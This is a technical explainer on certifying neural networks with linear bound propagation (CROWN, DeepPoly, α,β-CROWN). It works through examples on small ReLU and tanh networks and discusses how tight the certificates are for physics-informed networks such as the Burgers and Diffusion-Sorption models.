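# Certifying neural networks with linear bound propagation (CROWN), and how tight the certificates are for scientific models

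## Why test points are not enough, and what a certificate says

Linear bound propagation computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a neural network's output over a whole region of inputs. Its best-known form is CROWN, published in 2018. Researchers first used the method to prove that small changes to an image would not change a classifier's output, and later extended it to networks that solve physics equations.

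Such a bound is a certificate, meaning a computed limit that holds at every input in a stated region. Testing gives less, because even a large test set contains only finitely many inputs. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) make the same distinction in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*.

### Bounding a network over a region

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation, to every entry. Starting from the input z⁽⁰⁾ = x, an L-layer network computes

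y⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾,  z⁽ᵏ⁾ = σ(y⁽ᵏ⁾),

and its output is g(x) = y⁽ᴸ⁾, with no activation after the last layer. Two common activations are ReLU, which is max(0, t), and tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to read. It has three hidden ReLU neurons and returns the larger of its two inputs:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

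Bollig then keeps the structure but replaces the weights with values like 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and it is no longer clear what the network computes. Real networks resemble this second network but are much larger.

The verification problem is to find the minimum and maximum of a network g over a region C, or at least to bound them. The region is usually a box, which gives each input a lowest and highest value, or a norm ball, which contains every point within a distance ε of a chosen centre. (If the distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, the ball is itself a box.) Many practical questions can be put in this form. For example, a classifier is robust around an image if, for each wrong class, the score of that class minus the score of the right one stays below zero throughout the ball. An upper bound below zero on each of these differences proves that the classifier is robust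 there.

The simplest way to get a bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) writes each interval as a midpoint μ and a radius r. The linear part of a layer maps the midpoint to Wμ + b and the radius to |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. An increasing activation such as ReLU or tanh then acts on the two ends of each interval. The computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

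When both inputs to Bollig's maximum network lie between 0 and 1, the hidden neurons receive x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂, which lie in [−1, 1], [0, 1] and [−1, 0]. After ReLU, the intervals are [0, 1], [0, 1] and [0, 0]. The output adds the first two and subtracts the third, so IBP gives the range [0, 2]. The upper bound is correct but twice as high as necessary, because the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. The first neuron reaches 1 only when x₂ = 0 and the second only when x₂ = 1. IBP does not track this dependence, so it adds two maxima that can never occur together. Linear bound propagation keeps part of the dependence by expressing each bound as a linear function of earlier layers or of the input. For this network, it lowers the upper bound from 2 to 1.5.

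### Sound, complete, and hard

A method is sound if no input in the region produces an output outside its bounds, even when those bounds are loose. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove any claim it is used to check. IBP is sound but not complete. For example, its upper bound of 2 can't establish whether the output stays below 1.2.

The annual competition for verification tools rewards both properties, though not equally. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), each problem consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a genuine counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It combines linear bound propagation with branch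 and bound, which splits a problem into smaller cases and bounds each one.

Computing the exact maximum is not always practical. A ReLU neuron is either off, with output zero, or on, with output equal to its input. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function and its maximum is easy to compute. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Exact methods use a constraint solver to handle these combinations. They are sound and complete but exponentially slow in the worst case, as the survey *When to Trust AI* (2023) notes of one such solver.

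Better engineering will not remove that worst case. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the solver, classified verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks as NP-complete. No known algorithm for NP-complete problems avoids exponential time on the worst inputs, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proved a matching hardness result for networks with one hidden layer and one output. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), it is NP-hard even to approximate the worst-case output of a repeatedly applied ReLU network, four neurons wide, to within an error smaller than 1/4. With smooth activations like tanh, exact verification falls outside the classical complexity classes.

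So a fast, sound method has to be loose on some networks, unless P = NP. A useful measure of looseness is the gap between the certified value and the largest value found by sampling. The true maximum is at least the sampled value and at most the certified one, so if the gap is small, the maximum is known for practical purposes.

Choosing test points cleverly can raise the lower bound on a network's worst-case error, but it cannot provide an upper bound. Gowal and colleagues give an example in which a small network classifies a handwritten eight. They searched for a change that would cause a misclassification by following the network's gradient for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same permitted distance that the network classified as a two.

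### Networks that solve differential equations

A differential equation relates an unknown function to its own rates of change. A standard example is Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow:

u_t + u u_x − (0.01/π) u_xx = 0.

Here u(t, x) is the velocity of a fluid at time t and position x along a line. The term u_t is the rate of change of velocity at a fixed position. The term u u_x describes convection, in which the fluid carries its own velocity with it, so faster fluid catches up with slower fluid ahead and the velocity profile steepens. The last term contains the curvature u_xx and acts as viscosity, which smooths the profile. Its coefficient is only about 0.003, so the smoothing is weak.

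An equation like this needs initial and boundary conditions to have a unique solution. In *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017) used the initial velocity u(0, x) = −sin(πx) on the interval from −1 to 1 and held the velocity at zero at both ends. The fluid then flows towards the centre from both sides and forms a very steep front there around t = 0.4.

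Their paper introduced the physics-informed neural network (PINN), a network u_θ(t, x) trained to satisfy the equation and its side conditions. Automatic differentiation supplies the network's derivatives, and substituting them into the equation gives the residual,

f_θ = ∂u_θ/∂t + u_θ ∂u_θ/∂x − (0.01/π) ∂²u_θ/∂x².

An exact solution has zero residual everywhere. Training reduces the average squared residual at a finite set of collocation points and the squared mismatch at points on the boundary and at the starting time. For Burgers' equation, Raissi and colleagues used 10,000 collocation points, 100 boundary and starting points, and a tanh network with 3,021 parameters. The average error against the known solution was under 0.1%.

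The training objective does not directly limit the residual between the collocation points. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the resulting error can be in principle. Its example uses the equation u = 0 and the training points 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. The candidate solution is zero at each training point, climbs to 1 with slope 2ⁿ, stays there, and drops back just before the next point. Its training error is exactly zero for every n, but when n is large it differs from the true solution by 1 over nearly all of the interval. Limiting how steep the candidate can be prevents this, whereas adding training points does not. *On the convergence of PINNs* (2023) proves a related result for standard PINNs, whose training loss can approach zero while the error averaged over the whole domain is infinite.

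Those cases were constructed, but *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (Andersen and Matsubara, 2026) found milder versions in ordinary training runs. On an equation that only carries a wave along at high speed, the network learned to output zero over most of the domain. The residual dipped at the collocation points and was large between them. A denser set of random test points exposed the failure, which suggests the obvious remedy of testing on many fresh points.

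### The Diffusion-Sorption network

The remedy fails when the bad region is too small for the sample to hit. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024) examined a published PINN for the Diffusion-Sorption equation, which models a contaminant spreading through groundwater while the surrounding material soaks up some of it. The network is appealing because it takes 2.7 milliseconds, while a classical solver takes about a minute.

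Eiras and colleagues evaluated the squared residual at 10,000 random points in the domain and found a maximum of 0.0011. With a million points, the maximum was 21.09, about 19,000 times higher. The network's solution was also off by 0.99 at the worst sampled point, although the true solution lies between 0 and 1.

If the bad region fills a fraction p of the domain, then N independent uniform samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 1/100,000, ten thousand samples miss it about 90% of the time, and a million samples almost never do. A million samples would probably still miss a region a thousand times smaller, and a tester does not know p in advance.

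Two of the four PINNs in the study had almost the same maximum at both sample sizes, so the results don't show that sampling usually misleads. The maximum for the Burgers network rose about fifteenfold, from 0.0012 to 0.018, and only the one for Diffusion-Sorption jumped by orders of magnitude. But nothing in the smaller sample indicated which maxima would rise. A certificate instead gives an upper bound for the whole domain. For the Diffusion-Sorption network, ∂-CROWN, the extension of CROWN that Eiras and colleagues built for PINNs, put the squared residual at no more than 21.34.

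### A tiny ball or the whole domain

Certifying a PINN differs from certifying an image classifier in more than the quantity being certified. One of the larger robustness problems in Gowal and colleagues' work uses colour images of 64 × 64 pixels, so each image has 12,288 input numbers, and each number may move by 1/255 of its range. The region to certify is very small in each dimension but has 12,288 dimensions. Each proof also covers only one image, so results in that field are given as the percentage of test images certified. Gowal and colleagues could certify about 6% of the test set for this problem.

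A PINN certificate has to cover the entire domain on which someone will use the solution. The input intervals are therefore wide, which loosens the bounds from any method that encloses curves between straight lines. But the Burgers network has only two inputs, time and position, and even a time-dependent problem in three-dimensional space has four. With so few inputs, a verifier can go on splitting the domain for millions of rounds. Halving every side of a two-dimensional box produces 4 smaller boxes, while doing the same to the image ball would produce 2¹²²⁸⁸ pieces, a number with about 3,700 digits.

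Having few inputs does not by itself make verification easy. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved that verification remains NP-complete for ReLU networks only four neurons wide with a single input between 0 and 1. Their networks are deep and pack 2ⁿ separate cases into tiny stretches of that interval, so the function varies on an exponentially fine scale. Splitting the input range helps when the function has little fine-scale variation within each piece. Most trained PINNs presumably have much less of this variation than these constructions, but the Diffusion-Sorption network shows that this isn't safe to assume.

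A robustness proof needs only the correct sign, so a loose bound may be enough. But for a PINN, the bound's value is the result, so the result includes all of the bound's looseness.

### Reading a certificate

Anyone who meets a certificate should ask which quantity it bounds, over which region, and how far it lies above the true value.

The quantity may be the network's output, its residual, or its solution error, which is the difference between the network and the true solution. Hsiang and colleagues point out that the solution error can be large even when the residual is small, if the equation amplifies small disturbances. The 21.34 above is a squared residual, so the residual itself is at most about 4.6. Eiras and colleagues caution against comparing residuals across different equations, because their terms have different natural sizes.

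A certificate applies only to the region it covers. A certificate for Burgers' equation up to t = 1 gives no information about t = 1.1, and one that covers only the points of a grid gives none about the points between them. The second problem is serious for neural operators, which are networks that take a whole function as input.

The distance above the true value is the easiest of the three to overlook, since a large certified residual can mean a bad network or just a loose bound. A sampled maximum, which is a lower bound on the true maximum, helps to tell which. For Diffusion-Sorption, the sampled maximum is 21.09 and the certified bound is 21.34, about 1% higher, so the network's residual really is large. It is useful to check which figure is which, because an appendix to the paper by Eiras and colleagues lists 21.09 under a heading for certified upper bounds, while the main results give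 it as the sampled maximum.

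## How linear bounds are carried through a network

A network with no activations would be easy to bound. Each layer would only multiply by a matrix and add a constant, so the whole network would reduce to one linear function of the input, which takes its extreme values over a box at the corners. *BaB-ND* (2024), a paper on motion planning, starts its explanation of CROWN with this case.

Because activations are not linear, CROWN bounds each one above and below with straight lines that are valid over the range of values that can enter the neuron. The network's output then lies between two linear functions of the input, which are easy to maximise and minimise.

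Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* to compute how far an image can change before a classifier might change its answer. The method first bounds the values that can enter each neuron (its pre-activation bounds). It uses these to choose two lines, called the neuron's relaxation, that bound the activation function from above and below. It then substitutes the lines backwards from the output to the input, which gives a linear function of the input. The last step, concretisation, takes the minimum or maximum of that function over the input region. *Closing the Loop* (2026) still describes this family of methods, linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis (LiRPA), as the basis of state-of-the-art verification.

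### Two lines around each activation

Suppose the value y entering a neuron always lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, ReLU(y) is just y over the whole range, and if u ≤ 0 it is zero. In both cases the neuron is already linear and the two lines coincide with it, so nothing is lost. Only a range that straddles zero contains the kink, and there CROWN uses

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),  with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

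The upper line is the chord that joins the two ends of the graph, and any lower line would pass below the graph at one of those ends. The lower line passes through the kink, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph. Fast-Lin, a slightly older method that handles only ReLU, gives the lower line the same slope as the chord. Zhang and colleagues instead choose the α that minimizes the area between the line and the graph. That area is (αl² + (1 − α)u²)/2, which is linear in α, so the minimum is at α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and at α = 0 otherwise.

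This freedom tightened the certificates on benchmark image classifiers. For a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin could certify changes of up to 0.00134 per colour value as harmless, while CROWN could certify changes of up to 0.00169, a gain of 26%. CROWN took about twice as long to compute.

Tanh is curved everywhere except at a single point, so its relaxation always loses something. The curve is convex (it bends upwards) for negative inputs and concave (it bends downwards) for positive ones. The two useful lines are the chord,

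tanh(l) + s(y − l),  s = (tanh u − tanh l)/(u − l),

and the tangent at a point d,

tanh(d) + (1 − tanh² d)(y − d).

If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave over the whole range, so the chord lies below it and a tangent at any d between l and u lies above it. If u ≤ 0, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one.

When the range straddles zero, the chord can cross the curve. CROWN then draws the upper line from the left end of the curve, (l, tanh l), so that it touches the curve at some d ≥ 0. This happens when

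(tanh d − tanh l)/(d − l) = 1 − tanh² d.

The equation has no closed-form solution, but a binary search finds d quickly. The resulting line is a valid upper bound on both sides of zero. On the positive side, the curve is concave, so its tangent lies above it. On the negative side, the curve is convex, so it stays below any line that meets it at the left end and is above it at zero. If d is larger than u, the chord lies above the curve and can be used as the upper line instead. The lower line is constructed symmetrically. It starts from the right end and touches the curve at some d ≤ 0, with the chord as the fallback if d is less than l.

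For example, on the range from −1 to 2, the upper line touches the curve near y = 0.46 and has slope 0.82. At y = 2 the line is at 1.69, while tanh(2) is only 0.96, so the line is 0.72 too high there. On a range ten times narrower, from −0.1 to 0.2, the line constructed the same way is only 0.002 too high at the right end.

Linear bounds stay linear when they are summed, however many layers they pass through. Zhang and colleagues also tried parabolas, which fit more closely than lines. But summing parabolas gives a quadratic function of the earlier layer, which can be hard to maximise unless one restricts which neurons get a parabola.

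### Substituting backwards

To bound one output g(x) from above, CROWN keeps an inequality of the form

g(x) ≤ a⁽ᵏ⁾ y⁽ᵏ⁾ + c⁽ᵏ⁾,

where y⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the values entering the activations of layer k, a⁽ᵏ⁾ is a row of coefficients and c⁽ᵏ⁾ is a number. At the last layer the inequality is trivial, since a⁽ᴸ⁾ simply picks out the output and c⁽ᴸ⁾ is zero. Each round moves the inequality one layer closer to the input.

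First, substitute y⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾. This is exact, and it gives each neuron i of the layer before a coefficient vᵢ, the i-th entry of a⁽ᵏ⁾W⁽ᵏ⁾. Next, replace that neuron's activation with one of its two lines, sᵢy + tᵢ. The choice depends on the sign of vᵢ. If vᵢ is positive, a larger activation would raise the total, so an upper bound needs the upper line. If vᵢ is negative, a smaller activation would raise the total, and the lower line is the safe one. The new coefficients and constant are

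aᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = vᵢ sᵢ,  c⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = c⁽ᵏ⁾ + a⁽ᵏ⁾ b⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σᵢ vᵢ tᵢ.

After the first layer, only the input remains, so g(x) ≤ Ax + c, where A is a single row of coefficients and c is a constant. The same procedure with the two lines swapped gives the lower bound.

Concretisation over a box is then immediate: set each input to its highest value if its coefficient in A is positive and to its lowest value if it is negative. For a norm ball of radius ε around x₀, write x = x₀ + δ, where the p-norm of δ is at most ε. Hölder's inequality says that Aδ can be at most ε‖A‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ in the ball attains this value. So the bound is

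g(x) ≤ Ax₀ + ε‖A‖_q + c.

For Euclidean distance, p and q are both 2. If ε instead limits the largest change in any coordinate, q is 1 and ‖A‖_q is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which agrees with the rule for boxes. These calculations don't need an optimisation solver.

### A worked example

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a network with two hidden neurons. It equals |x|, so its true range on [−1, 2] is [0, 2]. Interval bound propagation bounds ReLU(x) by [0, 2] and ReLU(−x) by [0, 1], then adds the two intervals to get [0, 3].

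CROWN starts from the same ranges for the values entering the neurons, which are [−1, 2] for x and [−2, 1] for −x. Both straddle zero. The upper lines, written in terms of x, are

ReLU(x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1),  ReLU(−x) ≤ (1/3)(2 − x).

Both neurons have coefficient +1 in the output, so the upper bound is the sum of their upper lines, (x + 4)/3. Its maximum on [−1, 2] is 2, at x = 2, which equals the network's true maximum on that interval.

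The bound is tighter than the interval bound because the lines are added while they are still functions of x, which lets the term 2x/3 partly cancel against −x/3. Taking each line's maximum first and then adding would give 2 + 1 = 3, the same as the interval bound. That sum is too large because the maxima occur at different inputs, x = 2 for the ReLU(x) line and x = −1 for the ReLU(−x) line. The relaxation errors do not cancel, because every line errs on the safe side. They add up, so the combined upper line is 4/3 at x = 0, although f(0) is zero. This does not affect the bound here because the line's maximum is elsewhere.

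The bound of 1.5 for Bollig's maximum network is derived the same way. With both inputs between 0 and 1, only ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has an input that can be either negative or positive, and its upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The other two neurons are exactly x₂ and 0. The sum gives an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches its maximum of 1.5 when both inputs are 1.

CROWN's lower bound on f is worse than the 0 from interval bounds. For ReLU(x), u = 2 is larger than |l| = 1, so CROWN's rule sets α = 1 and the lower line is x. For ReLU(−x), the rule sets α = 0 and the lower line is zero. Together they give f(x) ≥ x, which has a minimum of −1 on [−1, 2], so CROWN's range is [−1, 2].

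Other slopes would have given a better bound. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the two neurons, the lower bound is (α₁ − α₂)x, so its slope can be anything from −1 to 1. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) gives the same range as the full set of valid slopes for the absolute value. Equal slopes give the exact answer, 0, and Fast-Lin's slopes, 2/3 and 1/3, give −1/3. CROWN's rule selects the line x because it is closest to |x| on average. The area between x and |x| on this interval is 1, while the area between 0 and |x| is 2.5. But the certificate depends only on the lowest point of the line. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) states more generally that lines that are optimal for each neuron may not give the tightest final bound. Later methods, such as the one in *Beta-CROWN* (2021), therefore optimise α.

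The weakness also appears in real networks. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested a small handwritten-digit classifier whose training had made its interval bounds tight. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of its range, interval bounds left 10.68% of the test images uncertified, compared with 65.26% for CROWN and 97.77% for a method equivalent to Fast-Lin. So linear bounds do not beat intervals on every network, though they usually do on networks with ordinary training.

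One remedy is to set α = 0 for every ReLU neuron whose input interval straddles zero. Both lines then stay inside the interval that IBP would use for that neuron, so the result can't be looser than IBP's. Another is to compute both kinds of bound and keep the tighter bound at each end, which is sound because the true value satisfies both. For f, this gives [0, 2].

### Every layer needs its own bounds first

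The example had one hidden layer, so interval arithmetic on the input gave exact pre-activation bounds. Deeper layers need more steps. To draw the lines in layer 5, for example, CROWN needs l and u for every neuron in that layer. It finds them by treating each of those neurons as an output and substituting backwards to the input. This substitution uses the lines in layers 1 to 4, so CROWN has to work through the layers in order.

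Looseness builds up with depth. If the bounds on layer 2 are too wide, its lines have to enclose the activations over values that never occur, which makes the bounds on layer 3 wider still, and so on. The tanh example above shows how sensitive the lines are to the width of the range. With ReLU, a slightly tighter bound can also show that a neuron's input never crosses zero, which eliminates that neuron's error.

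The lines also depend on the region. Changing ε changes every l and u, and therefore every slope, so the formula above can't be solved directly for the largest ε at which the classifier's prediction provably stays the same. Zhang and colleagues instead search for this ε by trial, repeating the whole calculation for each value.

The cost follows from counting the backward passes. Take a network with L layers of d neurons. Moving one row of coefficients back through one layer means multiplying it by a d × d matrix, which takes about d² operations. For a neuron in layer k there are about k such steps, so its bounds take about kd² operations, and the d neurons of that layer take kd³. Adding this up for k = 1 to L gives

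d³(1 + 2 + … + L) ≈ L²d³/2,

so the cost grows as L²d³, which is the figure in the 2018 paper. One ordinary evaluation of the network takes about Ld² operations. Full CROWN is therefore slower by a factor of about Ld, or roughly the number of neurons.

For image classifiers that factor is large, but Zhang and colleagues still certified a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. Networks with tanh or similar activations took only about 20% longer than ReLU networks. *Reluplex*, which computes exact answers, could take several hours for 300 neurons. For PINNs the factor is much smaller. The Burgers network that Raissi and colleagues trained has eight hidden layers of 20 neurons, so a full CROWN bound takes about as much computation as one or two hundred evaluations of the network. This makes it practical for a verifier to compute separate bounds for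 many small pieces of the domain.

### Forward, backward and mixed propagation

Most of the computation goes into the intermediate bounds, and there are faster ways to get them. CROWN-IBP, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed for use during training, runs interval bound propagation through the network once, draws all the lines from those intervals, and then makes a single backward pass from the output. With n outputs, the backward pass takes about nLd² operations, or n times as many as an ordinary evaluation. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives pseudocode for both methods, which use the same backward pass and differ only in how they get the layer bounds. The lines in CROWN-IBP are usually looser because the intervals are wider.

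One can also carry linear bounds forwards, computing each neuron's upper and lower linear functions of the input from those of the previous layer. Each function has one coefficient per input dimension, so the computation required is roughly that of an ordinary evaluation multiplied by the number of inputs. This is a lot for an image with thousands of pixels, but little for a PINN whose only inputs are t and x.

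Forward propagation tends to be looser than backward propagation, and a small network from Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, shows why. Its first layer computes

r₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂),  r₂ = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂),

and its output is

−2 ReLU(4r₁ − 2r₂) + ReLU(2r₁ + r₂),

with x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3. Here α is 0 for every neuron that straddles zero.

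| Method | Rough cost, in network evaluations | Range for this network |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 2 | [−56, 32] |
| Forward linear bounds | number of inputs | [−56, 24.3] |
| IBP, then one backward pass | number of outputs | [−42, 24.3] |
| Backward passes for every neuron (CROWN) | number of neurons | [−42, 24.3] |
| True range | | [−33, 18.9] |

The forward and backward passes give different lower bounds. Both replace ReLU(4r₁ − 2r₂) with its upper line, 0.4375 times (4r₁ − 2r₂ + 36), while ReLU(2r₁ + r₂) is always active and equals 2r₁ + r₂. The neuron r₁ therefore reaches the output by two paths, with coefficient −3.5 on one and +2 on the other. A backward pass adds these to get −1.5 before choosing a line for r₁. A forward pass has already replaced r₁ with lines before the last layer, so it multiplies the upper line by −3.5 and the lower line by +2, as though r₁ could be large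 on one path and zero on the other. Interval bounds make the same error one layer earlier in the worked example.

The hybrid needs less computation than full CROWN and gives equally tight bounds here, because the intervals for the hidden neurons happen to lead to the same lines. This is unlikely in deeper networks.

On larger models the ranking is less predictable. Xu and colleagues tested normally trained classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive, allowing one word to be replaced by a synonym. For a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, intervals certified an accuracy of 0.6%, forward bounds 60.6%, and forward bounds followed by a backward pass 65.0%. Its accuracy on unchanged text was 82.0%. For an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, none of these methods certified more than 0.6%.

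The backward pass can stop at an intermediate layer and substitute the numerical bounds already available there. This reduces computation but loses any cancellation that would have occurred between that layer and the input. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) develops a relaxed version of CROWN whose time and memory grow linearly with the size of the network.

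### DeepPoly, the same idea from program analysis

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, arrived at nearly the same method from abstract interpretation, which checks software by following sets of possible values through a program rather than one value at a time. Their system, DeepPoly, treats a network as a program with one assignment per neuron. For each variable, it stores an upper and a lower linear bound in terms of earlier variables, together with a numerical interval that it finds by substituting the linear bounds repeatedly until only the inputs remain. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) puts CROWN and DeepPoly in one framework and attributes their advantage over earlier methods to a shared strategy for choosing the lines.

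The ReLU rule is the same as CROWN's, including the choice of the slope that gives the smallest area. Singh and colleagues also explain why they keep only one lower line per neuron, although the lines 0 and y are both valid and using both would fit the graph better. With both lines, a sum of two such neurons would have four lower bounds, one for each combination of lines, and a sum of p neurons would have 2ᵖ.

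When x₁ and x₂ are both between −1 and 1, the maximum of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 2. Adding the numerical maxima of the two neurons gives an upper bound of 4. Replacing each ReLU with its linear upper bound and substituting back to the inputs gives x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

For tanh, DeepPoly uses a simpler rule than CROWN when the range straddles zero. It compares the curve's slopes at l and u, takes the smaller, and draws the upper line through the right end and the lower line through the left end with that slope. This needs no search. On the range from −1 to 2 the slope is only 0.07, so both lines are nearly flat. The upper line never exceeds tanh(2) = 0.96, whereas CROWN's reaches 1.69, but DeepPoly's upper line leaves more than three times as much area above the curve. The flat line gives a tighter final bound if the neuron's line goes straight to concretisation, but CROWN's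 closer fit is usually better if most of the line's slope will cancel against other neurons.

### From layered networks to any computation

Everything so far assumes a plain stack of layers, but many networks also add a layer's input back to its output or multiply two computed quantities together. Before 2020, researchers had to derive and code linear bounds by hand for each new architecture. Xu and colleagues compare this to the period before automatic differentiation, when people worked out gradients by hand for every network. Their library, auto_LiRPA, derives the bounds for a new architecture automatically.

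The library represents a computation as a graph. Each node is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, an addition or a tanh, and arrows lead from its inputs to it. Every type of operation comes with a local rule that takes the coefficients standing in front of the node and returns coefficients for the node's inputs, plus a constant. For a matrix multiplication the rule is exact. For an activation it picks the upper or lower line by sign, as described above. For an operation on two quantities, such as a product, the rule encloses the result between two planes,

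αy₁ + βy₂ + γ ≤ y₁y₂ ≤ α′y₁ + β′y₂ + γ′,

which are valid over the known ranges of y₁ and y₂.

The backward pass starts at the output with coefficient 1 and applies these rules node by node. The order matters when a node feeds several others, as r₁ does in the network above. The algorithm counts each node's unprocessed successors and visits the node only when that count reaches zero. By then it has added together the coefficients from all the node's successors, so any cancellation happens before it chooses a line.

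The result is sound because the inequality starts as a statement that the output equals itself, and each visit keeps it true by replacing one term with a valid bound on that term. The algorithm visits every intermediate node exactly once, so the final inequality involves only the graph's inputs. These inputs can include the network's weights as well as its data, and Xu and colleagues used this to bound how much small changes to the weights can change the training loss.

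The concretisation step can also handle regions other than boxes and balls. In the film review experiment, the region was the set of sentences in which at most a given number of words were changed to synonyms. To maximise a linear function over this set, one goes through the sentence word by word and keeps the best total for each number of replacements made so far.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) states that one backward pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation if the pre-activation bounds are already available. Its software has rules for ReLU, tanh, products, quotients, trigonometric functions and other operations, and users can add any operation for which they can compute a valid pair of linear bounds. The residual of Burgers' equation contains one such product, u_θ ∂u_θ/∂x, which multiplies the network's output by its derivative.

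## Tightening the bounds with better slopes, added constraints and splitting

CROWN's lower bound for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 2] is −1, although the function is never negative. Better slopes make this bound exact. In most networks, the bounds remain somewhat loose even with better slopes, and tightening them further requires either adding constraints that link several neurons or splitting the problem into smaller ones. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses all of these techniques and is named after two sets of parameters that it optimises.

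### Optimising the slopes

CROWN sets each ReLU neuron's lower slope α using only that neuron's range. α-CROWN instead searches for the slopes that give the best final bound.

The verifier searches for better values of α by gradient ascent. A backward pass consists of ordinary matrix operations, so automatic differentiation can compute how the final bound changes with each α. The verifier adjusts every α slightly to raise the lower bound, resets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, and repeats the pass.

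In the example, the lower bound is (α₁ − α₂)x, and the search starts from CROWN's choice, α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0. Each step moves both slopes by 0.1, which raises the bound by 0.2. After five steps, both slopes are 0.5 and the bound has risen from −1 to 0, which is exact.

All six of those bounds are sound, because every pair of slopes gives valid lines. A step that overshoots loosens the bound but leaves it valid, so the verifier can stop whenever its time runs out and keep the best bound so far.

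A neuron can also have different slopes in different backward passes. A first-layer neuron affects the pre-activation bounds of every later layer as well as the output, and each of those passes can use any valid line for it. α,β-CROWN therefore optimises the intermediate bounds together with the final one. For tanh, the tangent point can replace α as the parameter being optimised.

The price is repetition. Twenty steps take at least twenty backward passes, plus the gradient computations.

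### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Changing α moves only the lower line. The upper line for a ReLU neuron is the chord, which is already the lowest valid straight line at every point of the range, so running the optimisation for longer does not reduce the error the chord introduces.

In the DeepPoly example, the function is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Each chord is the tightest linear upper bound for its own neuron, but together they give an upper bound of 3, while the true maximum is 2.

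The tightest convex description of a straddling ReLU neuron is a triangle, formed by the chord and both of the lower lines, 0 and y. A linear programming (LP) solver can use the full triangle at every neuron, so for given pre-activation bounds, no choice of α gives a tighter bound than the LP. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman and colleagues showed that this LP is the limit for a family of methods that relax each neuron separately, a limit known as the convex relaxation barrier. They computed it for image classifiers and found that a considerable gap to the true robustness remained. For the two-neuron function, the barrier is 3.

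To get a bound below 3, a verifier must use information about both neurons together, which it can obtain by considering separate cases or by adding inequalities that involve several neurons.

### Splitting neurons

Splitting a ReLU neuron at zero gives two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The neuron is linear in both, so its relaxation error disappears. The verifier bounds each case, sets aside those it can settle, and splits another neuron in the rest. Once no neuron in a case has an input range that crosses zero, the network is linear in that case, so the method is complete.

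Splitting both neurons of the two-neuron function gives four cases, in which the output is 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0. None of these exceeds 2, so the bound is exact. Splitting only the first neuron leaves the bound at 3, because when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 it becomes (3x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2, which equals 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. A verifier may therefore have to make several splits before the bound tightens, and each split can double the number of cases.

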